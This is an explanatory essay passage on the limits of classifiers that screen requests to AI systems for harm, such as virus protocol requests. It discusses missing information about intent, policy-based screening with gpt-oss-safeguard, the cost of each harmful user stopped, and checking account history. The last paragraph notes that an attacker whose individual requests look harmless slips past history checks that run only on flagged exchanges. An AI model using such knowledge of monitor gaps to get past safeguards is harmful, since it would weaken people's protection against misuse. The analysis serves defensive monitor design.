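A computer can check a Hamiltonian cycle using only the network and the route, but a request for a virus protocol may not contain enough information to show whether answering it would cause harm. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the same protocol in the same words, and 999 of them work on vaccines while one plans an attack. A classifier that reads only the exchange can either flag all 1,000 and be right once, or flag none and miss the attacker. More compute wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the person asking. Ball and colleagues describe a different limit, where the text contains the information but extracting it takes too long.

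Companies avoid the problem by counting policy breaches instead of bad intentions. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies the policy, so a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating that another site would allow. A clear policy gives the classifier something to check, but can hide part of the cost.

Suppose that 900 of the 950 true catches in the starting case come from legitimate researchers whose requests violate the policy. The operator still spends about $270,000 a day but stops only 50 people with harmful intentions, so stopping each one costs $5,400 instead of $284. The classifier's recall and false positive rate don't change.

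An account's history can supply some of the missing information. At the small checker's price, reading 20,000 tokens of history with every exchange would add $1.5 million a day to the cost in the example. Reading it only for flagged exchanges would add about $750 a day. The cheaper option works well for the vaccine researcher, whose request the classifier has already flagged, but it doesn't catch an attacker whose individual requests all look harmless.
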